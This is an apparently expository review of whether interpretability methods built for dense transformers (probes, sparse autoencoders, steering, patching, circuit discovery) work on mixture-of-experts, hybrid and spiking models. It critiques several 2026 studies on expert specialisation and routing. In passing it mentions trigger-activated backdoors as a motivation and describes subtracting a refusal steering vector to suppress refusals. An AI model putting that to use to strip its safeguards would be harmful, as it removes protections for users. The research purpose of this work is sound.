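# Do interpretability methods built for dense transformers work on sparse and spiking models?

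## What the methods do and what they assume about a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers train small classifiers to read properties from the network's internal state, break that state down into recognisable concepts, and edit it to see how the output changes. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where people hope these methods will expose problems that behavioural tests can miss, such as a backdoor that only a trigger phrase activates.

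Most of these methods come from work on dense transformers, language models that apply all of their weights to every piece of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long survey of the field, lists transferring the methods to other designs as an open problem. This now matters in practice because many of the strongest models with published designs are no longer dense. Some use only a small share of their weights for each piece of text, and others replace part of the transformer with a recurrent memory. A smaller line of research studies models that compute with discrete pulses, roughly as biological neurons do.

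### The dense transformer and the residual stream

A language model predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Inside a transformer, each token has a vector called the residual stream, usually a few thousand numbers long. It starts as an embedding, a vector the model learned for that token during training. Each layer reads the residual stream, computes an update and adds it to the stream.

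A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (or MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has added its part. Since every step is an addition, the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers wrote. A final matrix turns the last vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, so a researcher can ask how much any one component contributed to the model's answer. The equation leaves out a normalisation step, which for a fixed input acts approximately as a rescaling.

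### Reading a model: probes and sparse autoencoders

The vectors inside a running model are its activations, and the simplest tool for reading them is a probe. A researcher collects activations from labelled examples, say true and false statements, and fits a small classifier to them:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b).$$

The researcher trains only $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples means that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. The probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the label, or later layers may ignore the information. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels and compare its accuracy. If it learns them nearly as well as the real property, its original accuracy is very weak evidence about the model.

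A probe can detect only the concepts its user chose to look for. An open-ended search is difficult for a different reason: single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores each concept as a direction in its activation space, and stores many more concepts than the space has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Their overlap causes little interference if few concepts are active at once. The hypothesis is plausible but unproven, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

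Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The vector $z$ is longer than $x$, often four to eight times as long, and almost all of its entries are zero. Each entry is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ while keeping $z$ sparse, either by penalising its size or by keeping only its largest few entries. To find out what a latent stands for, people (or, more often now, another language model) read the passages that activate it most strongly. Many latents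 match a describable concept. Others duplicate each other or never activate, and a latent with a convincing label may still play no part in the model's computation.

### Changing a model: steering, patching and circuits

Steering tests whether a direction matters by pushing on it. The most common recipe takes the average activation over examples of a wanted behaviour, subtracts the average over examples of an unwanted one, and adds the difference back while the model runs:

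$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{wanted}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{unwanted}], \qquad \tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. For refusal, the two sets are prompts that the model declines and similar prompts that it answers. Adding the resulting vector makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. Steering takes little compute, needs no retraining and often works, but a vector that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

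Activation patching locates causes more precisely. Suppose a model completes one prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and a matching prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome". A researcher records the activation of some component $S$ in the Colosseum run, copies it into the Eiffel Tower run at the same place, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the answer moves towards "Rome", the component carried information about the city. The effect is

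$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $\tilde{h}_S$ is the copied activation and $M$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome".

Researchers repeat patching over many components and the connections between them to find a circuit, which is a subgraph of the model that is enough to carry out some task. Its nodes are attention heads, feed-forward layers or features, and its edges show where information flows. One automated procedure works backwards from the output and deletes every edge whose patching effect falls below a threshold. This takes a separate run for each edge, so researchers often estimate all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of $M$ with respect to that activation. The estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges. Attribution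 graphs apply a related idea to a single prompt.

### Four assumptions

Dense transformers make all of this convenient because they have four properties, which are easy to overlook until a model lacks one.

*Additivity* means that every layer adds its output to one shared vector. Circuit work relies heavily on additivity because it lets researchers split a result into contributions from separate parts. Steering also needs it, because later layers then process an added vector much as they would any other update. Probes don't require additivity, only a vector that contains the information being probed for.

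*Shared weights* means that the same weights act on every token. A circuit found on a hundred prompts is useful for the next prompt only if the model uses the same components on it. Patching compares two runs and attributes the difference to the copied activation, which is valid only if both runs used the same components.

*Smoothness* means that a small change to an activation has a small effect downstream. Steering depends on it when someone increases $\alpha$ gradually and expects behaviour to change gradually too, and the gradient shortcut for circuits depends on it even more. SAEs depend on it only when a researcher puts the reconstruction back into the model, because the reconstruction is never exact and its error must have little effect downstream.

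All the methods need *readability*, which means that activations are real-valued vectors that a researcher can record at a fixed point for every token.

| Method | Additivity | Shared weights | Smoothness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | No | Only inside a component | No | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Only inside a component | When its output replaces the activation | Yes |
| Steering vector | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
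| Activation patching | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Circuit discovery | Yes | Yes | For gradient estimates | Yes |

Whether a probe or sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on a sparse model depends partly on which activations it is trained on. The residual stream exists for every token, whatever the layers do, so a probe or SAE trained on it should usually still work. One trained on the neurons of a particular feed-forward network has no activations to read for tokens that skip that network.

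### The mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network in most or all layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts. A small learned map, the router, scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. This limits computation, since the model can hold many weights while using only a fraction of them on each token.

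For an input $x$, the router multiplies by a matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert and converts the scores to weights that sum to one. The layer keeps the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the top $k$ experts and adds up their outputs:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\exp\big((W_r x)_i\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((W_r x)_j\big)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

Some models rescale the chosen weights so that they sum to one again, and many add a shared expert that runs on every token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) defines routing sparsity as the share of experts that run, so two active experts out of eight gives 0.25, and a smaller number means sparser routing.

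As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and the token's vector is $x = (1.00,\ 0.50)$.

| Expert | Router row | Score | Weight $g_i$ | Expert output $E_i(x)$ | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 0.0) | 2.0 | 0.561 | (1, 0) | Yes |
| 2 | (0.0, 2.0) | 1.0 | 0.206 | (0, 2) | Yes |
| 3 | (1.4, −1.0) | 0.9 | 0.187 | (0, −2) | No |
| 4 | (−1.0, 1.0) | −0.5 | 0.046 | (−1, 0) | No |

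The router selects experts 1 and 2. The layer's output is 0.561 × (1, 0) + 0.206 × (0, 2) = (0.56, 0.41), and the residual stream becomes (1.56, 0.91). A real layer would not compute the outputs of experts 3 and 4, but the table lists them because the next step uses them.

If the input changes to (1.00, 0.45), and each expert's own output is held fixed for simplicity, the score of expert 2 falls to 0.90 and that of expert 3 rises to 0.95, so expert 3 runs instead of expert 2. The output becomes (0.57, −0.40). A change of 0.05 in one entry of the input has moved the second entry of the output from 0.41 to −0.40. This jump comes entirely from the cut-off between the experts that run and those that do not. If all four experts had run, the same entry would have gone from 0.04 to −0.02.

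An MoE layer keeps additivity, because it still adds $y$ to the residual stream. It lacks shared weights by design, and it is not smooth where two experts are nearly tied for the last place in the router's selection. The residual stream is still readable, but the neurons of an unselected expert have no value to read. Herbst and colleagues therefore trained probes on each expert's neurons using only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert.

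As Barez and colleagues point out, patching an activation at one MoE layer can also change which experts run in later layers, and the measured effect then mixes the contribution of the patched activation with the consequences of rerouting. Circuit discovery also has a larger space to search. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a fairly small language model with 23 MoE layers, each with 128 routed experts, of which six run for each token. That allows about 5.4 billion different sets of six experts in each layer.

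A state-space model such as Mamba stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state that it updates at every token. This weakens the readability assumption, because part of what the model has retained from the text is in that state rather than in the token's own vector. Neurons in a spiking neural network accumulate input until they reach a threshold, then send an all-or-nothing pulse, which weakens both the smoothness and readability assumptions. A weight-sparse model is trained so that most of its weights are exactly zero. This doesn't weaken any of the four assumptions, but it gives less reason to expect superposition, and therefore less reason to use an SAE.

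### Three things that can transfer

"Does interpretability transfer?" runs together three questions that can have different answers for the same pair of models.

A method transfers if it works when someone repeats the procedure from scratch on the new design. Researchers have computed new steering vectors for Mamba and for RWKV, another recurrent model. Barez and colleagues write that adapting steering and other transformer techniques has had varying success.

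Artefact transfer means that a particular trained probe, SAE or vector still works on another model. The shapes have to match first. The residual vectors in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* have 2,688 entries, while the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a width of 4,096 for its model, so an SAE built for one cannot take the other's activations as input. Solar Open 2 has the same width and number of layers as its predecessor, Solar Open 1, and starts from some of its weights, but it has 320 routed experts per layer instead of 128 and a different mix of attention. An SAE trained on the older model would run on the newer one without an error, but its latents might no longer mean the same things, since even ordinary fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept. The SAE could then give wrong readings, which is arguably worse than not fitting the model at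 all.

A finding transfers if a conclusion about one kind of model also holds for another. Work on dense models established that single neurons are mostly polysemantic. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons inside MoE experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the difference grows as routing gets sparser. The dense-model finding therefore holds for MoE experts only in a weaker form.

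Method transfer may be enough for a developer with access to a new model, who can collect new activations and train again. But safety arguments often depend on findings, and retraining a probe does not check whether those findings hold in the new model.

### How common sparse designs are in late 2026

MoE is now the normal choice for large open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka catalogues published designs, and his *Percent Active Parameters per Token* reports that the sparsest use around 3% of their parameters for each token: 2.9% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 3.1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and 3.2% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and several of its successors. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, which at its release ranked first or second among open-weight models on most agentic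 and coding benchmarks. Developers of closed models tend to disclose much less, so it is harder to establish how many of the most capable models use MoE.

Hybrids are common too, though they have not replaced attention. Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. It alternates standard attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less compute and can run as a recurrence. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a model that combines Mamba layers, attention and experts. But of the 138 designs Raschka counts in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 96 use some form of grouped-query attention, a memory-saving version of the ordinary mechanism.

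A few of the newest models also disturb assumptions that MoE leaves alone. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams, which the model mixes at every layer. If $X_\ell$ stacks the streams as rows, the update is

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, \mathcal{F}_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is the layer and the three mixing matrices depend on the input. There is no longer one obvious vector to probe or steer. Additivity is not quite lost, however. DeepSeek constrains $B_\ell$ so that each of its columns sums to one, and it follows that the sum of all the streams still changes only by a multiple of the layer's output. A researcher could fall back on that sum, although the layers themselves read a different weighted mix. The same model picks experts in its first few layers by a fixed function of the token's identity, so no edit to an activation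 can alter the routing there.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 20 encoder layers followed by 20 decoder layers, in which most prompt tokens skip the full decoder computation. A probe meant to read the user's request at a late layer may therefore have no activations to read for most of it. GLM-5.4 (dated 23 November 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*) runs layers 27 to 54 twice, for 106 layer applications from 78 distinct layers, so "the activation at layer 40" refers to two different vectors for each token.

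## What neurons and experts respond to in mixture-of-experts models

The finding that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models comes mainly from one set of experiments by Herbst and colleagues. If it holds, it would help interpretability, because developers are already making routing sparser to save compute. An auditor of such a model might be able to interpret single neurons, or whole experts, without first training an SAE for every layer.

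### Probing with a handful of neurons

The experiments use k-sparse probing, a method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, but a k-sparse probe can use only $k$ of them, so at $k = 1$ it has to detect a concept from a single neuron. If it succeeds, some neuron tracks that concept closely on its own. If the probe does badly at $k = 1$ but well at $k = 64$, the network spreads the concept over many neurons, as expected under superposition.

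Trying every possible set of $k$ neurons would take far too long, so Herbst and colleagues rank the neurons first. For a neuron with activation $h_j$ and a label $y$ that equals 1 when the concept is present, they compute

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y = 0]\,\big|,$$

and fit a logistic regression to the $k$ neurons with the largest $a_j$. They report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases that it detects):

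$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1.

The result depends heavily on the negative examples. If a dataset contains only the names of politicians and of other people, a neuron that responds to all political text would look like a politician detector. Gurnee and colleagues also found apparently monosemantic neurons in dense models, mostly in the middle layers, but thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about monosemanticity.

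### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues tested six dense and six MoE models on 58 concepts. These covered parts of speech, elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), elements of code such as function calls, and simple properties of text such as capital letters. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without, and trained on three quarters of the data. They started with $k = 1$ and doubled it until it reached 64.

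For a dense model, they probed the neurons of each feed-forward network and reported the best layer. For an MoE model, they probed every expert separately, on the tokens routed to it, and reported the best expert in the best layer.

Expert neurons did better than neurons in dense models in nearly every comparison between models with similar numbers of active parameters. The difference was largest at $k = 1$, where the experts' scores were often close to perfect. MoE models have more parameters in total, which could explain the difference, so the paper also compares models within one family. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, beat both the dense OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B.

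Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of its 128 experts, a routing sparsity of about 0.06, and its neurons scored higher than those of Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8 (0.25). Mixtral still scored higher than the dense models.

### Does the comparison favour MoE models?

Scoring a neuron only on the tokens routed to its expert is reasonable, and Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already done some of the sorting. But the score then ignores tokens sent to other experts. If the router sends 10% of all adjectives to one expert, and a single neuron there detects nearly all of those, the neuron gets an F1 close to 1 even though it misses at least 90% of the adjectives in the text. A dense neuron would have to detect nearly every adjective in the text to get the same score. The expert neuron may well be monosemantic, but a monitor built on it would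 miss most cases.

Herbst and colleagues balanced the positive and negative examples before filtering them, so the filter can also leave an expert with unequal numbers of each. A useless probe that labels every token positive scores 0.67 when half the tokens reaching an expert are positive, and 0.95 when 90% are.

Choosing the best expert is a separate problem. The table below gives the number of components each best score is chosen from and the average number of test tokens per component, both calculated from the published design.

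| Model | Routing sparsity | Components to choose from | Average test tokens per component | Total neurons probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 1,250 | 0.35 million |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 313 | 3.7 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 | 1.0 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0625 | 6,144 | 78 | 4.7 million |

If a probe is right 90% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 3.4 percentage points with 78 tokens and 0.8 with 1,250. The highest of several thousand such noisy scores will usually overstate the probe's true accuracy, at least when the same tokens are used to pick the probe and to score it. The paper describes a training set and a test set, but no third set for picking the probe. Sparser routing increases both the noise and the number of candidates, so this effect alone could produce some of the reported trend.

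The OLMo comparison is also inconclusive, because OLMoE has about the same number of parameters as OLMo-7B but three times as many neurons, and a model with more neurons has less need for superposition, whether or not it has a router. But the number of neurons can't explain everything, because Mixtral has more than three times as many neurons as OLMoE and still scored below the sparser models.

However, Mixtral is weak evidence for the trend because it is the only model tested at 0.25, and Herbst and colleagues ran it at reduced numerical precision. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suggest that Mixtral may also behave unusually because its developers probably made the experts from copies of a trained dense network, which would leave them less specialised.

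A fairer test would probe the dense model on the same filtered tokens and choose the best component on separate data. The paper controls for parameter counts instead. Without such a test, I would not rely much on the exact size of the MoE advantage, and I trust the trend with routing sparsity even less.

### Toy models and a matched pair

Small models trained for the purpose avoid some of these problems. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features and then reconstruct it. Because they chose the features themselves, they could measure superposition directly from the weights. If expert $e$ compresses its input to $m$ numbers with the matrix $W^e$, the number of features per dimension is

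$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\, \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $k$ is the number of active experts and $p_e$ is the average routing weight of expert $e$. The squared norm roughly counts the features that the expert represents. A dense network that stores two features in one dimension, as $+1$ and $-1$, has two features per dimension. Two equally used experts with one dimension and one feature each have $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which means no superposition.

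In one experiment, the networks had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense network had the most superposition, and dividing the dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts steadily reduced it. The share of active experts stayed between 0.20 and 0.25, so the reduction came from having more and smaller experts, not from sparser routing. The dense network always reconstructed its input more accurately than the MoE networks, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

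Another experiment did vary routing sparsity. Its networks had two or three features and one, two or three experts, only one of which ran at a time. In the dense case, with a single expert, small changes in a feature's rarity or importance could abruptly switch it into or out of superposition. With more experts, the transitions were more gradual and superposition was generally lower. This fits the trend in the large models but has a similar confound, because each added expert also gave the network more dimensions.

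Chaudhari and colleagues also use the word "monosemantic" differently. They call a feature monosemantic when it overlaps little with other features, even if its direction doesn't line up with a single neuron, so a network can be monosemantic in their sense and still have polysemantic neurons. Routing did not always remove the overlap. In a larger set of toy models with ordinary random initialisation, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature monosemantically.

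A comparison on real text gave less clear results. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer MoE model and a five-layer dense model, with equal numbers of active parameters, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. They then trained a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models from one set of latents, on the output of the third layer. They assigned a latent to one model if its decoder vector was much longer for that model than for the other.

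The crosscoder found 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the MoE model. The researchers concluded that the MoE model had learned fewer but more specialised features. The firing rates are evidence against greater specialisation, because a latent for a narrow concept should usually fire rarely, but MoE-only latents fired more often than shared ones and dense-only latents fired less often. Nobody has yet checked what these latents represent.

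The method needed adjusting because settings that worked for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version gave poor reconstructions here. The final crosscoder forces a group of latents to have the same direction in both models, which is questionable for two networks trained separately, since nothing makes their axes line up. The study also uses the output of a whole layer, so it can't confirm or refute the result about individual expert neurons.

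### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe each expert as a unit. They scored its importance for a token $x$ as

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2,$$

the routing weight times the length of the expert's output. This is the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream. From two million tokens of text, cut into 32-token snippets, they kept the 40 snippets with the highest scores for each expert.

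A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read 20 of these snippets along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a label of up to 12 words. In a separate role as scorer, the same model then received 10 more snippets from that expert and 10 from other experts in the layer, and used the label to tell the two groups apart. The researchers did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 were often above 0.9.

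Some experts are very narrow. One in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and another completes role-playing game terms. Coherent experts sometimes scored low because their labels were bad. Gemini described one expert as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, but the expert also predicted ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". The label had perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, for an F1 of 0.18.

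The high scores also call for caution. Labelling all 20 snippets positive would give 0.67, so 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. More importantly, an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the two million tokens, but the test uses only snippets from its top 40. The labels therefore describe what an expert does when its output is largest. An expert could hold several unrelated features, as Lasy and colleagues argue, and still get a good label if one of them dominates those snippets.

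The researchers also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. They had Gemini write 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts, with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the "the" before "room", and the target is "room". They multiplied each expert's output by the final matrix to estimate how much it added to the target's logit, and ranked the experts in the layer by this estimate.

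On most of these prompts, the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight. On control prompts written for other experts, the router selected it 20% of the time. But OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight may show only that the router selected the expert. The router would select a randomly chosen expert 12.5% of the time, so the control result is close to chance. The test is still useful evidence that the labels predict selection much better than chance and that the selected expert often makes the largest contribution. It removes nothing from the model, so it is weaker evidence of cause than patching an expert's output would be.

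### Topics, tokens or tasks

Early reports on MoE models disagreed about what experts do. The OLMoE and DeepSeek papers reported experts that specialized in subjects such as code or biology, while studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routing mostly followed syntax or token identity. Herbst and colleagues think that both accounts are incomplete and that experts perform narrow tasks, which may or may not belong to a single subject.

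The LaTeX expert shows how the disagreement could arise. Herbst and colleagues compared it with the average expert in its layer, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The tokens it received scored at most 0.065. The tokens it promoted scored 0.049 when the researchers divided the vocabulary into 10 broad groups, but 0.349 with 5,000 narrow ones. Someone who looked only at the routing, or only at broad subjects, would have seen very little specialisation.

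Other work from 2026 has not reached a consensus. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports separate experts for Java, geometry and arithmetic, which supports a fine-grained view. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, tripled the routing weight of one expert in each of ten models and improved the models' mathematics scores by 3% to 45%, so the chosen expert helps with mathematics, but it may also help with other tasks. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, found that only a minority of experts in three models had a clear preference for one domain.

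Wang and colleagues are more sceptical that experts can be interpreted. A router is a linear map, so it sends tokens with similar residual vectors to similar experts, and any specialisation comes from how the model arranges those vectors. Explaining the experts would then be at least as hard as explaining the residual stream. They also found that deeper layers can use nearly the same experts for unrelated texts.

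*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) proposes following a token's top expert through several layers instead. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same path through nine layers formed coherent groups, such as the English and Chinese words for "overseas". But with 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through those nine layers, so tokens that share one are likely to be very similar, whatever the individual experts do.

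In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in six models by the size of their contribution to the layer's output, including the routing weight, and took the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. The overlap within a domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected from the experts' neuron counts alone, so the samples shared specific neurons as well as experts.

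Only 28% to 40% of the neurons in a domain's set appeared in no other domain's set. The shared neurons can still have narrow functions, since one that closes brackets would matter for both mathematics and code. Between 13% and 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of the exclusive neurons, and those experts served other domains too. Deleting the experts most associated with a subject would therefore probably leave some of the model's ability in that subject intact and damage its performance on others.

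## Using sparse autoencoders to explain which expert is chosen

A label based on an expert's strongest outputs does not explain why the router picks that expert for its other tokens. The router's input is a residual vector in which many concepts overlap, so several research groups have used SAEs to separate those concepts and find the ones that affect the router's choice.

### Where to train the SAE

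Researchers can train an SAE at three points in an MoE layer. The residual stream before the router contains the information the router uses, and the layer's output contains the selected experts' contributions. The neurons inside a single expert would show how that expert computes its output, but few tokens reach them.

The average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives one token in 16. If a concept appears once in 100,000 tokens, an SAE on the residual stream would get 1,000 examples of it from 100 million tokens of text. An SAE inside one expert would get about 60 if the router sent the concept there at the average rate, and none if it always sent the concept to other experts. With so few examples, the SAE may never learn a latent for the concept, or may learn one that fits only a few particular passages. Covering the whole model would take 6,144 SAEs, one per expert. Each would have its own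 dictionary, so researchers would have to match up latents before comparing two experts.

The researchers behind *SAE Interprets MoE* avoided this problem by training on the output of the whole layer and dividing the result among the experts afterwards. That output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, and the encoder is linear apart from a constant and the final step that keeps only the largest latents. If latent $i$ survives that step, and has encoder row $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, its activation is exactly

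$$z_i = b_i + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} g_j(x)\; w_i \cdot E_j(x).$$

Each term in the sum is one expert's contribution. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest contributor supplied 51% of the positive total on average, although the largest routing weight averaged 23%. An expert can therefore be selected and still add very little to the concepts active on that token. The researchers called an expert dominant for a latent if its average share was at least 20%. In each of the three layers they tested, 57% to 62% of latents had exactly one dominant expert.

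SAEs on the residual stream need less adaptation. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses one procedure to train SAEs for every layer of five dense and two MoE models, and almost all of them have very few dead latents. The Qwen team also trained wider SAEs for the MoE models, with 64 latents per dimension instead of 16, to capture finer detail. The interpretability company Goodfire announced the first open SAEs for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters, in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. It released two, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics (Goodfire, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*).

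The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always returns the average.

| Model | Activations | Latents | Active per token | FVU, best to worst layer |
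|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Residual stream | 32,768 | 32 | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Residual stream | 131,072 | 128 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE layer output | 1,048,576 | 100 | 0.08 to 0.25 |

The first two rows come from Lasy and colleagues and the third from *SAE Interprets MoE*. The rows are not comparable because they use different activations and SAEs. An SAE can also have a low FVU and still miss the concepts of interest, because a few very large entries can account for most of a vector's variance while those concepts lie in the rest.

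Comparisons with dense models are harder to find. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a small MoE model and its dense counterpart. It explained about 87% of the variance, but that is a single figure for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the method to gpt-oss-20b and a dense model with 8 billion parameters, using 100 million pairs of activations. *Qwen-Scope* includes a better-matched pair, the dense Qwen3-1.7B and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their residual vectors have the same width, and each model has SAEs with 32K latents, 50 of them active per token. Running both on the same text would give a fairly direct comparison.

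### An early attempt on DeepSeek-R1

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested whether routing depends on a word's meaning or only on its spelling. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, used in either the same sense or two different senses, and asked the model to define the word in each sentence. For each pair, they counted the experts the model used in both runs.

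Two random selections of $k$ experts out of $N$ share $k^2/N$ experts on average, so the researchers rescaled the number of shared experts so that chance overlap scores 0 and complete overlap scores 1. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 routed experts, so chance overlap is $8^2/256 = 0.25$ experts. If two runs share four experts, the score is $(4 - 0.25)/(8 - 0.25) = 0.48$.

The overlap was higher when the word had the same sense, both in DeepSeek-R1 and in two versions of Mixtral. The difference was largest in the middle layers and grew with model size. This is good evidence that routing depends on more than the token itself, but weaker evidence that it depends on meaning, because a word used in the same sense also tends to have similar words around it. As Olson and colleagues acknowledge, DeepSeek-R1 also has far more experts than Mixtral, which could explain its larger difference without any effect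 of model size.

The researchers also trained an SAE on layer 7, using text that DeepSeek-R1 produced while working through a simulated laboratory task. One latent fired on "Wait", "probably" and "attempt", and the router tended to send those tokens to the same few experts. They concluded that experts specialise in styles of reasoning as well as in meanings.

That conclusion needs much better evidence. The SAE had 28,672 latents but only 200,000 training activations, about seven per latent, and at the reported batch size it would have seen each activation about 600 times. The researchers picked the example words by hand. The same experts also recur across unrelated latents. Experts 11, 15 and 90, for example, are prominent for both a latent linked to "hypothesis" and one linked to "UUID", a type of identifier code. These may simply be the experts chosen most often on this kind of text, and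 the study gives no baseline that would rule this out.

### How RouterInterp explains a routing decision

Lasy and colleagues tested a more systematic method, RouterInterp, on gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. They first checked that SAE latents contain enough information to predict routing. For each expert, they trained a logistic regression to predict from a token's latents whether the router would select that expert. They scored the predictions by macro-F1, the average of the experts' separate F1 scores.

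In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the SAE latents reached 0.73. Predictions from token identity alone reached 0.30, and adding the previous token raised this to 0.36. A probe on the 128 largest entries of the residual vector reached 0.59. But layer 12 was one of the better layers. In layer 16, the same SAE family scored 0.44, below the 0.56 from the largest entries. Its average over five layers was 0.65.

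The result for the largest entries fits a finding by Ye and colleagues that routers put most of their weight on dimensions where activations are already large. They also split each residual vector into the part that the router's matrix uses and a perpendicular part that cannot affect its choice. In the middle layers, language and token identity were mostly in the perpendicular part. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct both parts, so it may use much of its dictionary on information that has no effect on routing. Training an SAE only on the part the router uses might work better.

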